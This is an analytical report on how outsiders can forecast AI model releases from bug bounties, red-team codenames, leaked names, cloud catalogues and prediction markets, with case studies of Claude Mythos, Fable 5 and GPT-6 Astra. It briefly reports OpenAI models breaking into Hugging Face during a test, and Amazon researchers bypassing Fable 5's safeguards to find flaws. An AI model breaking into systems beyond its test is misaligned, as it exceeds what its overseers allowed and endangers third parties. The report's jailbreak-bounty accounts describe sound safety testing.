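A bug bounty pays participants for the serious flaws they find. Developers often announce these programmes, so they are easy to spot, but they are no easier to interpret than other outside testing. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a programme that offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across many topics. It ran from 14 to 18 May 2025. Participants attacked a new version of Anthropic's classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. The classifiers were protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which customers had been using since February. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an earlier challenge with the same design, in which testers attacked the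 classifiers on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A bounty of this kind shows that a safeguard is nearly ready. The developer may be holding back a new model until then, as Anthropic apparently did with Claude Opus 4, which came out on 22 May with stronger protections. But developers also improve safeguards on models they already sell. On the day Opus 4 launched, Anthropic moved the bounty's participants to a new programme that used Opus 4, so the testing continued after the release.

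Government institutes and independent evaluators reveal the least in advance. Anthropic disclosed only when it launched Claude Fable 5 that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in "a brief initial testing window". Readers learned of METR's findings on Claude Fable 5.1 from the model's system card. The security firm Pattern Labs tested Claude 4's hacking ability, and Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) came out 54 days after the release.

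Safety reports on other subjects sometimes mention an unreleased model. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal "Model 2" that outperformed Claude Mythos 5. Rockweew's *Anthropic tem modelo interno que supera Claude anterior e freia ataques* (2026) reports that the company revealed an internal model better than Mythos 5.1 two months later. These disclosures are unusually reliable because they come from the developer, but neither gave a launch date.

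Testers may not know the date either. For Claude 4, Anthropic's internal red team wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities, a second internal team criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided which safeguards the model needed. Outside testing was one of several inputs to that decision. The end of a testing round therefore doesn't mean the company has decided to launch, and a bad result can delay the launch.

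### Anthropic's test codenames

Anthropic's codenames give the longest run of such reports. The table follows six names from the first report to the release that came next.

| Name under test | First reported | Prediction at the time | Release that followed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | About 13 May 2025 | Late May or early June | Claude 4, 22 May 2025 | 9 days |
| Neptune v3 | Probably late June or early July 2025 | Claude 4.1 or 4.2 in three to four weeks | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | 4 to 6 weeks (est.) |
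| Neptune v4 | 1 August 2025 | Not before a week or two of testing | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | 4 days |
| Jupiter | 1 May 2026 | 6 May | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 (probable match) | 27 days |
| Oceanus | 3 June 2026 | Second half of June | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 (probable match) | 6 days |
| Fable 5.1 | 28 July 2026 | August | Claude Fable 5.1, about 1 September 2026 | About 35 days |

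A release followed each name within about six weeks, but only the Neptune prediction was clearly right about the timing. Jupiter's supposed launch date was 22 days too early. Fable 5 was released a week before its predicted period began, and Fable 5.1 about a day after its predicted month ended.

Even the successful Neptune forecast may have been based on a misreading. TestingCatalog (2025) described Neptune as a new model in safety testing until 18 May. Anthropic's bounty, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ended the same day. Anthropic's announcement doesn't use the name Neptune, so there could have been two tests at once. If there was only one, the testers were attacking a safeguard on an old model, and the forecast was correct because the next model happened to need that safeguard.

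By that summer the same website was calling Neptune a safety system. TestingCatalog's *Red teams access Niptune v3 in lead-up to new Claude model* still predicted a new model within weeks. But TestingCatalog's *Claude Neptune v3 shows major math gains in red team testing* reported that testers had been told the name was an alias "matching the configuration and classifiers currently used for Claude Opus 4". The testers may have been using Opus 4, perhaps in the bounty programme that began on its launch day. Neither report is dated, and the table's estimate is based on a remark about competitors' releases expected "throughout July".

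*The Claude 4 Upgrade Nobody Saw Coming*, an AI For Business newsletter, reported on this basis that Anthropic was about to launch a product called Claude Neptune V3 that would benefit accountants and teachers, but no such product came out.

The Jupiter forecast relied on one precedent. In 2025 Anthropic tested Neptune and then presented Claude 4 at its developer conference. TestingCatalog's *Anthropic tests Jupiter-v1-p ahead of its developer conference* (2026) reasoned that if Anthropic repeated this pattern, it would launch Jupiter at the next conference, on 6 May. Three days after that article, TLDR AI's *Claude Jupiter, Codex pets, Replit's margin lead* (2026) repeated the prediction in a newsletter that advertises 1.1 million readers. On the morning of the conference, Doolpa's *Anthropic Opens Code with Claude in San Francisco* (2026) said the tests had "all but confirmed" a new flagship.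 The second and third reports added no evidence, but a reader who saw all three might have grown more confident with each one.

Anthropic announced no model that day. The conference was about a computing deal with SpaceX, higher usage limits and new features for agents, according to VibecodedThis' *Code with Claude SF Recap* (2026).

It is less certain which model Jupiter became. AInauten had guessed Claude Sonnet 4.8. On 26 May APIYI, an unofficial reseller, was selling access to "claude-jupiter-v1-p" as a preview of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) dates that model's release to 28 May. The reseller correctly named a model that Anthropic had not yet announced, which makes its claim more credible. But it also had a commercial reason to call its product the next flagship, and rumours about Opus 4.8 were already circulating. Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed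 that Jupiter was Opus 4.8.

The Oceanus sighting came six days before the launch, but it added less information than that suggests. Anthropic had already said in late May that Mythos-class models would reach customers within weeks, as The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet* reported. The sighting narrowed that window, but TestingCatalog's *Anthropic started red teaming new Mythos models, first results* (2026) predicted the wrong fortnight, on the grounds that red teams usually get a week or two before a launch. Testing had probably started before the sighting, because Anthropic's launch announcement mentions more than 1,000 hours of work by bounty participants, which would have required about 20 people working eight hours a day for six days.

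### How often a release would have followed anyway

A codename helps predict a release only if releases follow it sooner than they follow an ordinary day. The 2026 release dates allow a rough check. Between 16 April and 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, with gaps of 42, 12, 21, 24 and 39 days. On 127 of those 138 days, or 92 per cent, the next release was no more than five weeks away. All three of the year's codenames in the table were followed by a release within five weeks, but three dates chosen at random probably would have been too.

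A two-week window is a harder test, since a release was at most two weeks away on 68 of the 138 days (49 per cent). Only one of the three codename reports, the one on Oceanus, fell on one of those days. Three reports are far too few to show that codenames are useless, but they don't support the common claim that red-teaming means a launch within two weeks.

The evidence from 2025 is somewhat better because Anthropic released models less often. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February and Opus 4.1 on 5 August, only about 17 per cent of days fell within the two weeks before a release, but two of the three Neptune reports did. The same trace can therefore become less informative as a company releases models more often, even if its testing habits stay the same.

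### OpenAI's calls for testers

OpenAI has sometimes recruited testers in public. On 20 December 2024 it presented two models, o3 and o3-mini, and invited safety researchers to apply for early access by 10 January 2025. It released o3-mini on 31 January, 42 days after the call, and o3 on 16 April, 117 days after it. Outsiders could not have used the call to infer that the models existed, because OpenAI revealed them in the same announcement. The call was also a poor guide to timing, because the two releases came eleven weeks apart. OpenAI has also had a standing network of outside red teamers since 2023, so it can find testers without a public call.

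OpenAI's biology bounties have come too late to give advance notice of a release. It opened applications for one on 17 July 2025, the day it launched ChatGPT agent, and for another in late August, after it had released GPT-5. As at Anthropic, participants looked for universal jailbreaks in the safeguards.

Leaked test names led to a more accurate forecast in one case. On 5 June 2026 a social media user reported that OpenAI was testing two versions, a release candidate called kindle-alpha and another called kepler-alpha. TestingCatalog quoted the user, took kindle-alpha to be GPT-5.6, and expected it in the second half of June. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June, within the forecast period, but didn't release it to the public until 9 July.

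### Traces in products

Other traces come from software that has to be ready on launch day, and developers need to prepare some of it further in advance than the rest.

| Kind of trace | Case | First seen | Release | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous model on a comparison site | "summit" on LMArena | Late July 2025 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | About 2 weeks |
| Unnamed model on a routing service | "Quasar Alpha" on OpenRouter | Early April 2025 | GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | About 10 days |
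| Entry in a coding tool's menu | "Honeycomb" in Cursor | 8 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 (unconfirmed match) | 16 days |
| Name in an app's settings files | Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 1 day |
| Name on a cloud service | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 2 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | A few days |
| Name on a cloud service | Claude Sonnet 5 | About 1 February 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 5 months |
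| Open-source library change | Qwen3 in Transformers | Late March 2025 | 28 April 2025 | About 5 weeks |
| Model card published early | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | The same day | Hours |

**Anonymous models.** LMArena shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. Developers can enter an unreleased model under an invented name to see how people like it. OpenRouter, which passes programmers' requests on to many companies' models, offers similar trials. In both cases above, the site or the developer later confirmed which model it was.

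Until a developer identifies an unnamed model, users can only guess who made it. In autumn 2025 an unnamed model called Cheetah appeared in Cursor, a popular coding tool. In *Cheetah*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, one person thought it resembled Claude but suspected it was Gemini 3. Another was certain it came from xAI, citing its cosmic metaphors and a joke about the number 42. Cursor later said Cheetah was its own prototype. AIgazine's *Gemini 3.0 Appears in Cursor Alongside Stealth Cheetah Model* reported that Google's Gemini 3.0 had appeared in Cursor's model menu under its real name. That was much better evidence of a Google release.

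A correct identification can also mislead, because developers test many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena before it released Llama 4. Meta released only two Llama 4 models in April 2025. Someone who identified a variant could reasonably have concluded that Llama 4 was coming, but not that Meta would release that variant.

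**App code and menus.** The settings files that revealed Claude Opus 4.1 already contained a line of marketing text, which a developer has no reason to write for an experiment. TestingCatalog's *Claude 4.1 likely in internal testing as Anthropic prepares safety checks* (2025) noted that a similar find had once preceded a Claude release by less than a week. It gave more weight to the Neptune v4 tests, which suggested a longer wait, but Anthropic released the model the next day. When two traces suggest different release dates, the one from the later stage of preparation is probably more reliable.

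Honeycomb, a vaguer find, appeared in Cursor's menu for a few hours, according to Valletta Software's *Claude Opus 5 Next Week?* (2026). The entry described an "Anthropic research model" in early access with a context window of a million tokens. Observers argued that it must be a flagship because the next small Claude model would have a smaller window. One expected it by the end of July. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, reported the launch on 24 July, though nobody seems to have confirmed that Opus 5 was Honeycomb.

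By 15 July, Valletta Software had checked 13 rumours about that launch and found that only one was backed by something verifiable, the menu entry. Two accounts had posted nearly the same words, which others might have counted as two confirmations. Some of the unsupported rumours still gave the right week. Anthropic had released three models in about five weeks, so "next week" was a reasonable guess even for someone with no information about the launch.

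**Cloud catalogues.** Google sells access to Claude through its Vertex AI service. Over the weekend of 31 January 2026, a screenshot spread of what appeared to be a Vertex log containing the name claude-sonnet-5@20260203. In *Anthropic "Fennec" leak signals imminent Claude Sonnet 5 launch*, Çıtak (2026) pointed out that the final digits matched 3 February, which many people took for the launch date. Çıtak also gave a reason to doubt this, which was that Claude Opus 4.5 had the date 1 November 2025 in its name but Anthropic released it on 24 November. The same 23-day gap would have put Sonnet 5's release around 26 February.

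Claude Sonnet 5 arrived on 30 June, according to Google Cloud. The screenshot may have been fake, since nobody could check the original log, as *Claude Sonnet 5 'Fennec' Leak* (Marco, 2026) objected at the time. Anthropic may instead have renamed the model, since it released Claude Sonnet 4.6 soon afterwards. *Claude Sonnet 5 'Fennec' Spotted in Vertex AI Logs* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reported that people searching the same servers had also found signs of Claude Opus 4.6, which was on sale by 5 February (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Announcing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Vertex AI*). The same servers thus produced an excellent warning of one release within days of a very bad warning of another, which got the headlines.

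Valletta Software later cited the Sonnet 5 name and an Opus 4.7 entry on a quota page as evidence that Vertex reveals models early. The quota page entry was found on 16 April 2026, the day Opus 4.7 came out. Both are real leaks, but a forecaster who relied on them would have expected a release anywhere from the same afternoon to five months later.

**Open-source libraries.** Companies that let people download their models want them to run on common open-source software from the first day, so they or their partners publicly add support before release. Support for Alibaba's Qwen3 appeared in Transformers, a widely used library, about five weeks before the model's release. The proposed code can also reveal the models' design and sizes. This evidence is useful for predicting releases from many Chinese developers, but hardly at all for OpenAI's or Anthropic's main models, which run only on computers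 that the companies or their cloud partners control.

**Documents published early** leave the least doubt because they name the model and often describe its abilities, but they usually give very short notice. Readers found Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro a few hours before the launch. In May 2025 *Time* put an article about Claude 4 Opus online too soon and then removed it, as Fast Feed's *Time Magazine appears to accidentally publish embargoed story confirming new Anthropic model* recounts. Anthropic's livestream followed on 22 May. Drafts can give more notice, as when Fortune (2026) found an unpublished Anthropic post about Claude Mythos in March.

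### The traces nobody counts

Trackers can report a new model name the day they find it, but if no release follows, there is no specific day to report that. The public record therefore favors names that led to releases. Valletta Software mentions that some early-access models in Cursor disappeared and were never released, but it doesn't name any. Public reports seem to contain no clear case of an Anthropic red-team codename that wasn't followed by a release. That could mean such cases are rare, or that people forget them.

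In a few documented cases, a model name found in code did not predict a release. PixelMind AI listed Claude Sonnet 4.8 among the models mentioned in a leak of Anthropic's code and noted that it had not yet shipped. The next Sonnet was Sonnet 5. The leak also pointed to Opus 4.8, which was released, so a writer looking back for successes could cite the same leak as proof that the method works.

Matching codenames to releases causes a second bias. If the forecast is only that "a new Claude" will follow a codename, the next release always fits, and observers can decide afterwards which model the name belonged to. Two rows of the codename table depend on matches that Anthropic hasn't confirmed. If Jupiter was an early version of some other model, its lead time is longer than 27 days, or it has none.

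The table suggests that when several people report that red teams have a named Anthropic model, some release tends to follow in four days to six weeks. We can't calculate a likelihood ratio from it without knowing how often such reports appear when no release is coming. The table also doesn't show that a release is nearly certain. The six names preceded only five separate releases, and five successes out of five are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 48 per cent. The rate could be even lower if people have forgotten reports that no release followed. The table is also weak evidence about other companies, which may organise their tests differently.

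A better record would take little work. Someone would write down each trace on the day it appeared, along with its source, the kind of release it was supposed to precede and a deadline for that release, and would keep the entry whether or not the release followed. On 25 November 2026, *Leo Says Anthropic Is Testing Opus 5.6 With Some Claude Users* (Cole, 2026) reported that some customers seemed to be getting answers from an unannounced model. The evidence was a set of selected outputs and a screenshot in which the model was still labelled "Opus 5.5 Extra". For this trace, a useful entry would predict the public release of a model named Opus 5.6 by 30 December, five weeks later, and would count a release under any other name as a failure.

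## What could outsiders see before Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra?

Company documents and news reports contain enough dates to build such a record, after the fact, for two closely watched models of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders had some notice of both releases, with the best warning of Mythos coming from a mistake and the best warnings of Astra from OpenAI itself. Hardly any of the notice came from preparations that an analyst could have listed in advance.

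### The Mythos leak

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, after seeing signs in training that the model would have very strong general capabilities. Outsiders did not learn about the internal use or the signs until the system card of 7 April. The most capable model discussed in Anthropic's latest risk report was Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. In early March, a careful observer could have concluded only that Anthropic would probably release another model within a few months, based on its past record.

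On the evening of 26 March, Fortune published Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026). Two security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, had separately found unpublished files from Anthropic's website in a store that anyone could search. Pauwels counted nearly 3,000. One was a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos, in which Anthropic had written that training was complete, that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release, and that organisations would get it early to strengthen their software against attack.

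When Fortune asked, Anthropic confirmed that "early access customers" were testing a new model, the most capable it had built, so a reader of the article should have been almost certain that the model existed. The draft alone would have been weaker evidence, because a draft can be out of date or abandoned, and many of the other files were leftovers from old posts. Since Anthropic had drafted the launch page and found the first customers, a reader could also reasonably have expected it to announce limited access within weeks and the public to wait longer. All of these expectations proved right. The exact date was harder to predict, because Nolan mentions that the draft had a publication date but does not give it.

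Anthropic's confirmation also leaves the date of the restricted release unclear. If any access for selected customers counts, the release began before 26 March and outsiders had no warning. The leak gave 12 days' notice of the announcement on 7 April, when Anthropic opened the model to a much larger group. The Jamaican trademark application for Claude Mythos is dated 27 March, the day after the Fortune article appeared. The leak may have prompted the application, and Fortune's readers would have learned nothing new from it.

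An analyst could reasonably include the drafting of a launch page in a list of release indicators, but outsiders saw Anthropic's page only by accident. Nolan's *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026) explains that Anthropic's publishing system made uploaded files public unless someone marked them private. Anthropic blamed "human error" and closed the file store after Fortune called. Other companies have made similar mistakes. In 2018, Apple exposed the names of new iPhones on its website a few hours before launch. Nolan adds that AI coding tools make such files easier to find. A monitoring team could search for them routinely, but couldn't count on finding any before a particular release.

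### From 50 partners to the public

On 7 April Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing*, which gave selected organisations Mythos Preview for defensive security work. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale largely because of its cyber capabilities, but noted in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules, had not required this. Outsiders therefore could not have predicted the decision from those rules alone.

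Anthropic also wrote in the system card that it was developing its next generation of models for general access, along with the safeguards they would need. An observer should have concluded that the public would probably get a different model from the one in the leak, and that its release date would depend on the safeguards. Fable 5, a new model, came out 63 days later.

Progress on those safeguards was nearly invisible from outside. In the month before launch, Anthropic transferred staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on them (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A company doesn't need to advertise internal transfers, so an analyst following Anthropic's job postings would have missed this.

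Outsiders got more useful notice from Anthropic's statements. In late May the company said that Mythos-class models would reach customers within weeks. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 organisations beyond the roughly 50 existing partners. After the May statement, this expansion looked more like one of the last steps before launch, though on its own it could have meant that Anthropic preferred wider restricted access to a public release. The Oceanus codename, which surfaced the next day, also suggested that a launch was near.

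Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, said the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026).

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to bar foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from both models immediately. It could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It therefore restricted internal deployment as well as both kinds of release.

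None of the public signals pointed to the government's order. The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Knowing the model's capabilities would not have helped an outsider predict the order, because when Anthropic checked, several weaker models found the same flaws and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The order came even though Anthropic had been working closely with several government agencies since April.

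Fable 5's return was easier to foresee. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. That week, sources told Axios that Fable 5 could return as early as the following week (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. The partial approval therefore gave five days' notice. Selected organisations regained access before the public did, much as in an ordinary staged release.

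Fable 5 came back with slightly different safeguards. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

### GPT-6 Astra: from a demonstration to a delay

The public first learned of Astra in the last week of July 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* relays a report in The Information, based on three people familiar with the plans, that Sam Altman had demonstrated the model to politicians and regulators in Washington. OpenAI was already testing it but had not set a release date or decided whether to call it GPT-6. A company has little reason to show regulators a model it does not expect to release, so a release within a few months was already likely.

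OpenAI used the name in public on 1 August, when *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited the solutions of ten open problems to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". This is also the clearest public evidence of when internal use began, as OpenAI gives no starting date in Astra's system card. Staff had also used the model to turn the solutions into ten papers, so they had probably been working with it for some time before August.

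On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy, this broadly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day, along with a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI did not mention a release date in the post, but a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of "their plans to delay the release". This was probably the most useful remark of the day for a forecaster, because it suggested that OpenAI had already planned a release.

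After 7 August, a careful observer should have thought a release unlikely within the next fortnight but very likely by the end of the year. A forecast centred on late September would have been reasonable, though the release came about three weeks earlier.

OpenAI's next statement came on 18 August, 16 days before Astra's release. OpenAI wrote that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. A reader could easily have concluded that the release was months away. OpenAI did not make clear until September that the run on hold was for later versions.

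On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, that its safeguards were good enough for release, and that it would be available "soon". Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the release had already slipped by "a certain number of weeks". After the announcement, a release within two weeks was close to certain, and it began two days later. That same day, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) published Altman's confirmation that the administration had reviewed Astra, which was too late to help outsiders predict the release.

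### When did the public get Astra?

On 3 September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access to the model for a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying users "over the coming days". That day's entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) called it "not yet generally available". The next day an OpenAI manager wrote that the rollout had reached Plus, one of the company's cheaper subscriptions, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. But Plus subscribers could use it only in the tools for long tasks and programming, and some paying customers were still waiting. Altman called the rollout "messy". On 7 September Plus users still couldn't use Astra in the ordinary chat window.

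The public release therefore began on 4 September at the earliest and took several days. Forecasters need to decide beforehand whether partial access counts as public, because that could determine whether a forecast that Astra would be public by 4 September was right.

### Lead times to the four events

The table shows how much notice each disclosure gave. For Mythos, it uses Mythos Preview's dates for internal use and restricted release, and Fable 5's date for public release. For Astra, it uses 4 September as the public release date.

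| What outsiders learned | Source | Start of training run | Internal deployment | Restricted release | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos draft, 26 March | Accident, then developer's statement | Too late | 30 days too late | 12 days | 75 days |
| Glasswing and system card, 7 April | Developer's statement | Too late | 42 days too late | Same day | 63 days |
| "Within weeks", late May | Developer's statement | Too late | Too late | Too late | About 12 days |
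| Glasswing expansion, 2 June | Preparation, announced by the developer | Too late | Too late | Too late | 7 days |
| Astra demonstrations, late July | Preparation, revealed by unnamed sources | Too late | Too late | About 5 weeks | About 5 weeks |
| Astra's maths results, 1 August | Developer's statement | Too late | Too late | 33 days | 34 days |
| Cyber warning and delay, 7 August | Developer's statement and an official | Too late | Too late | 27 days | 28 days |
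| Paused training, 18 August | Developer's statement | Too late | Too late | 16 days | 17 days |
| Safety update, 1 September | Developer's statement | Too late | Too late | 2 days | 3 days |

The restricted-release column measures lead times to the announced programmes. Customers had tested Mythos earlier, and American officials had reviewed Astra before its launch, so the lead times to first outside access were shorter, and perhaps zero.

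By the rough estimates given earlier, cyber defenders need two to six weeks' notice before a restricted release and one to three months' before a public one. Before the restricted releases, the Mythos leak gave them slightly less than two weeks, and the first news of Astra gave them about five. Before the public releases, they had 75 days for Fable 5, although in March they could not have known that a public model would follow so soon. They again had about five weeks for Astra, because OpenAI gave its first subscribers access only a day after its first partners. Safety researchers and regulators who wanted to discuss safeguards for internal use got no advance notice in either case.

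Few of these warnings came from observing preparations. An analyst could list in advance steps such as showing a model to regulators and recruiting more partners, but outsiders learned about the regulators from unnamed sources and about the partners from Anthropic. Developers choose whether and when to make statements, so OpenAI could have withheld every post in the table if it had wanted to surprise its competitors.

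On launch day, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. This was presumably Abilene, where two buildings, enough for about 100,000 chips, were running by 22 April even by Oracle's cautious account. An outsider could therefore have known 19 weeks before the restricted release that OpenAI had enough chips there for a run of roughly that size, but not when the run began.

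A forecaster who ignored all this evidence might have predicted the date about as well. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, and GPT-5.6 reached its first partners 64 days later, on 26 June. Adding another 64 days gives 29 August, five days before Astra launched. A forecaster could also have assumed that officials began a 30-day review, the longest the June executive order allowed, on 7 August. That review would have ended on 6 September, three days after the launch. Both rules are crude and easy to find in hindsight, and they rely on a single precedent and a guess. Prediction markets' odds for Astra are a fairer comparison because traders set them beforehand.

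### How safety decisions changed the dates

A test result can hold back a finished model, as it did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had written in the March draft that training was complete, and customers were already using the model, but Anthropic kept it off general sale because of its performance in cyber tests. Someone who had forecast the release from the end of training, as was possible for many earlier models, would have wrongly expected a general release.

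Astra is a less clear case, because OpenAI delayed parts of its development as well as its release, and did so for two reasons. In July, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to secure its systems. Tests of Astra's own cyber capabilities then led OpenAI to take more time. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Smuggled the Announcement of Astra, Its Next AI Model* notes that OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Astra was not involved, but a forecaster could have guessed that an incident this serious would slow the company's other models.

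OpenAI based its decision of 6 August on cyber evaluations from the previous few days, so hardly anyone could have had much warning of the result. The risk of such a result was easier to foresee, because OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability, the level below Critical, and Astra was meant to be a stronger model. A forecaster who knew this could have allowed for a delay of several weeks even before OpenAI announced one. OpenAI's statement that the safeguards were sufficient was the strongest sign that release was near, because it removed the main known obstacle.

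A government can also act after the release, as it did with Fable 5. Customers could not use the model on 20 June, although on 10 June almost anyone would have put the chance that they could at close to 100 per cent. The risk of withdrawal is hard to estimate, because one withdrawal among the six Anthropic releases between 16 April and 1 September is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent. A company planning to rely on a new model should therefore forecast both when the model will launch and whether it will still be available when the company needs it.

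After the withdrawal, Anthropic promised to give government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards to test before a broad release. If officials find problems then, the result will more often be a delayed launch than a withdrawal. In later disputes, outsiders may therefore see only that an expected model has not appeared.

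## How well do prediction markets time model releases?

On prediction markets, people buy and sell contracts on future events. In mid-August 2026, traders on Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, put the chance that OpenAI would release its new model by 15 September at about 59 per cent, and by the end of that month at about 72 per cent, according to 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a Taiwanese news article. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, before both dates. However, research on other subjects suggests that market prices are much better evidence of whether something will happen than of when.

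### How a deadline contract works

Most bets on release dates are about whether a model will be released by a given date. On Polymarket, one dollar's worth of cryptocurrency buys a Yes share and a No share, and the winning share pays a dollar once the outcome is known. Suppose a Yes share costs 59 cents. A trader who puts the chance of release at 70 per cent expects to make 11 cents a share, so she buys, which tends to push the price up. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent buys No instead. Readers treat the price as a probability, here 59 per cent. This ignores interest and assumes that traders don't want extra compensation for risk. If hardly anyone is trading, the price may reflect only one person's opinion.

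Polymarket often lists one question with several deadlines. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, call this a deadline ladder. A release by 31 August is also a release by 15 September, so the price should rise with each later deadline. The difference between two neighbouring prices is the probability that the release falls between those dates. Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) opened on 1 August, the day OpenAI first used the name in public. By 14 August it had these prices:

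| Deadline | Price | Chance of release since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | 1% | 1% |
| 31 August | 13% | 12% |
| 15 September | 40% | 27% |
| 30 September | 78% | 38% |
| 31 October | 89% | 11% |

The remaining 11 per cent covers a release after October or no release. If the chance is the same on each day between two deadlines, the median date is 18 September, two weeks after the public release began.

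The prices in the Taiwanese article date from about 18 August. In those few days the price for 15 September rose from 40 to 59 per cent, while the price for 30 September fell from 78 to 72. Traders had become slightly less confident of a release by the end of September, but much more confident that if it came by then, it would come by the 15th. The median date moved to around 10 September, about a week after the actual release. It is hard to know why the prices moved. By 14 August people had traded only $13,473 on the 15 September deadline, so one confident buyer could have changed the price a lot.

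Traders on Myriad, a smaller platform, gave about a 39 per cent chance to the week from 31 August to 6 September, which turned out to be correct. But the same article says they considered 30 September the most likely deadline, at 31 per cent, so the two figures probably come from separate questions.

### Did the phased release count?

Under Polymarket's rules, the model had to be available to the general public. An open beta or open waiting list would count, but a closed beta or any other private access would not. The 3 September release to selected organisations therefore did not count. The rules don't mention partial access like that given to Plus subscribers the next day. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud customers could use the model from 8 September. On any reasonable reading, OpenAI missed the 31 August deadline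 and met the 15 September one with a week to spare.

A deadline of 3 or 4 September could easily have led to a dispute. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and anyone can challenge it. If someone does, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the outcome. When a contract's deadline falls close to a release, traders are therefore also betting on how these voters will interpret the word "public".

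The model's name can matter as much as the kind of access. Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* tracked a separate contract, which stood at 21 per cent in mid-August, about half the 14 August price of the Astra contract with the same deadline. OpenAI had not yet decided whether to call the model GPT-6, and traders may have doubted that it would. But they had traded only $10.64 in the previous 24 hours, so the price may have been out of date.

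Prices can also change a lot over a few months. According to Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* (2026), the contract on that question fell about 20 points in the week to 25 April, to 57 per cent. OpenAI had just released its latest model as GPT-5.5, which probably disappointed people who expected it to be GPT-6. By July, the contract was back up to about 78 per cent.

### Scoring the Astra forecast

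The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score:

**Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²**

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. The 59 per cent price for 15 September scores (0.59 − 1)² = 0.168, and the 72 per cent price for the end of the month scores 0.078.

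Four days earlier, the 40 per cent price for a release by 15 September would have scored 0.36, which is worse than tossing a coin. The average score for all five deadlines that day was still 0.088, because most of the others were easy, such as whether the release would come by the following day. Adding easy deadlines improves the average score without making the forecasts more useful. A single release also settled all five contracts, so they amount to one test.

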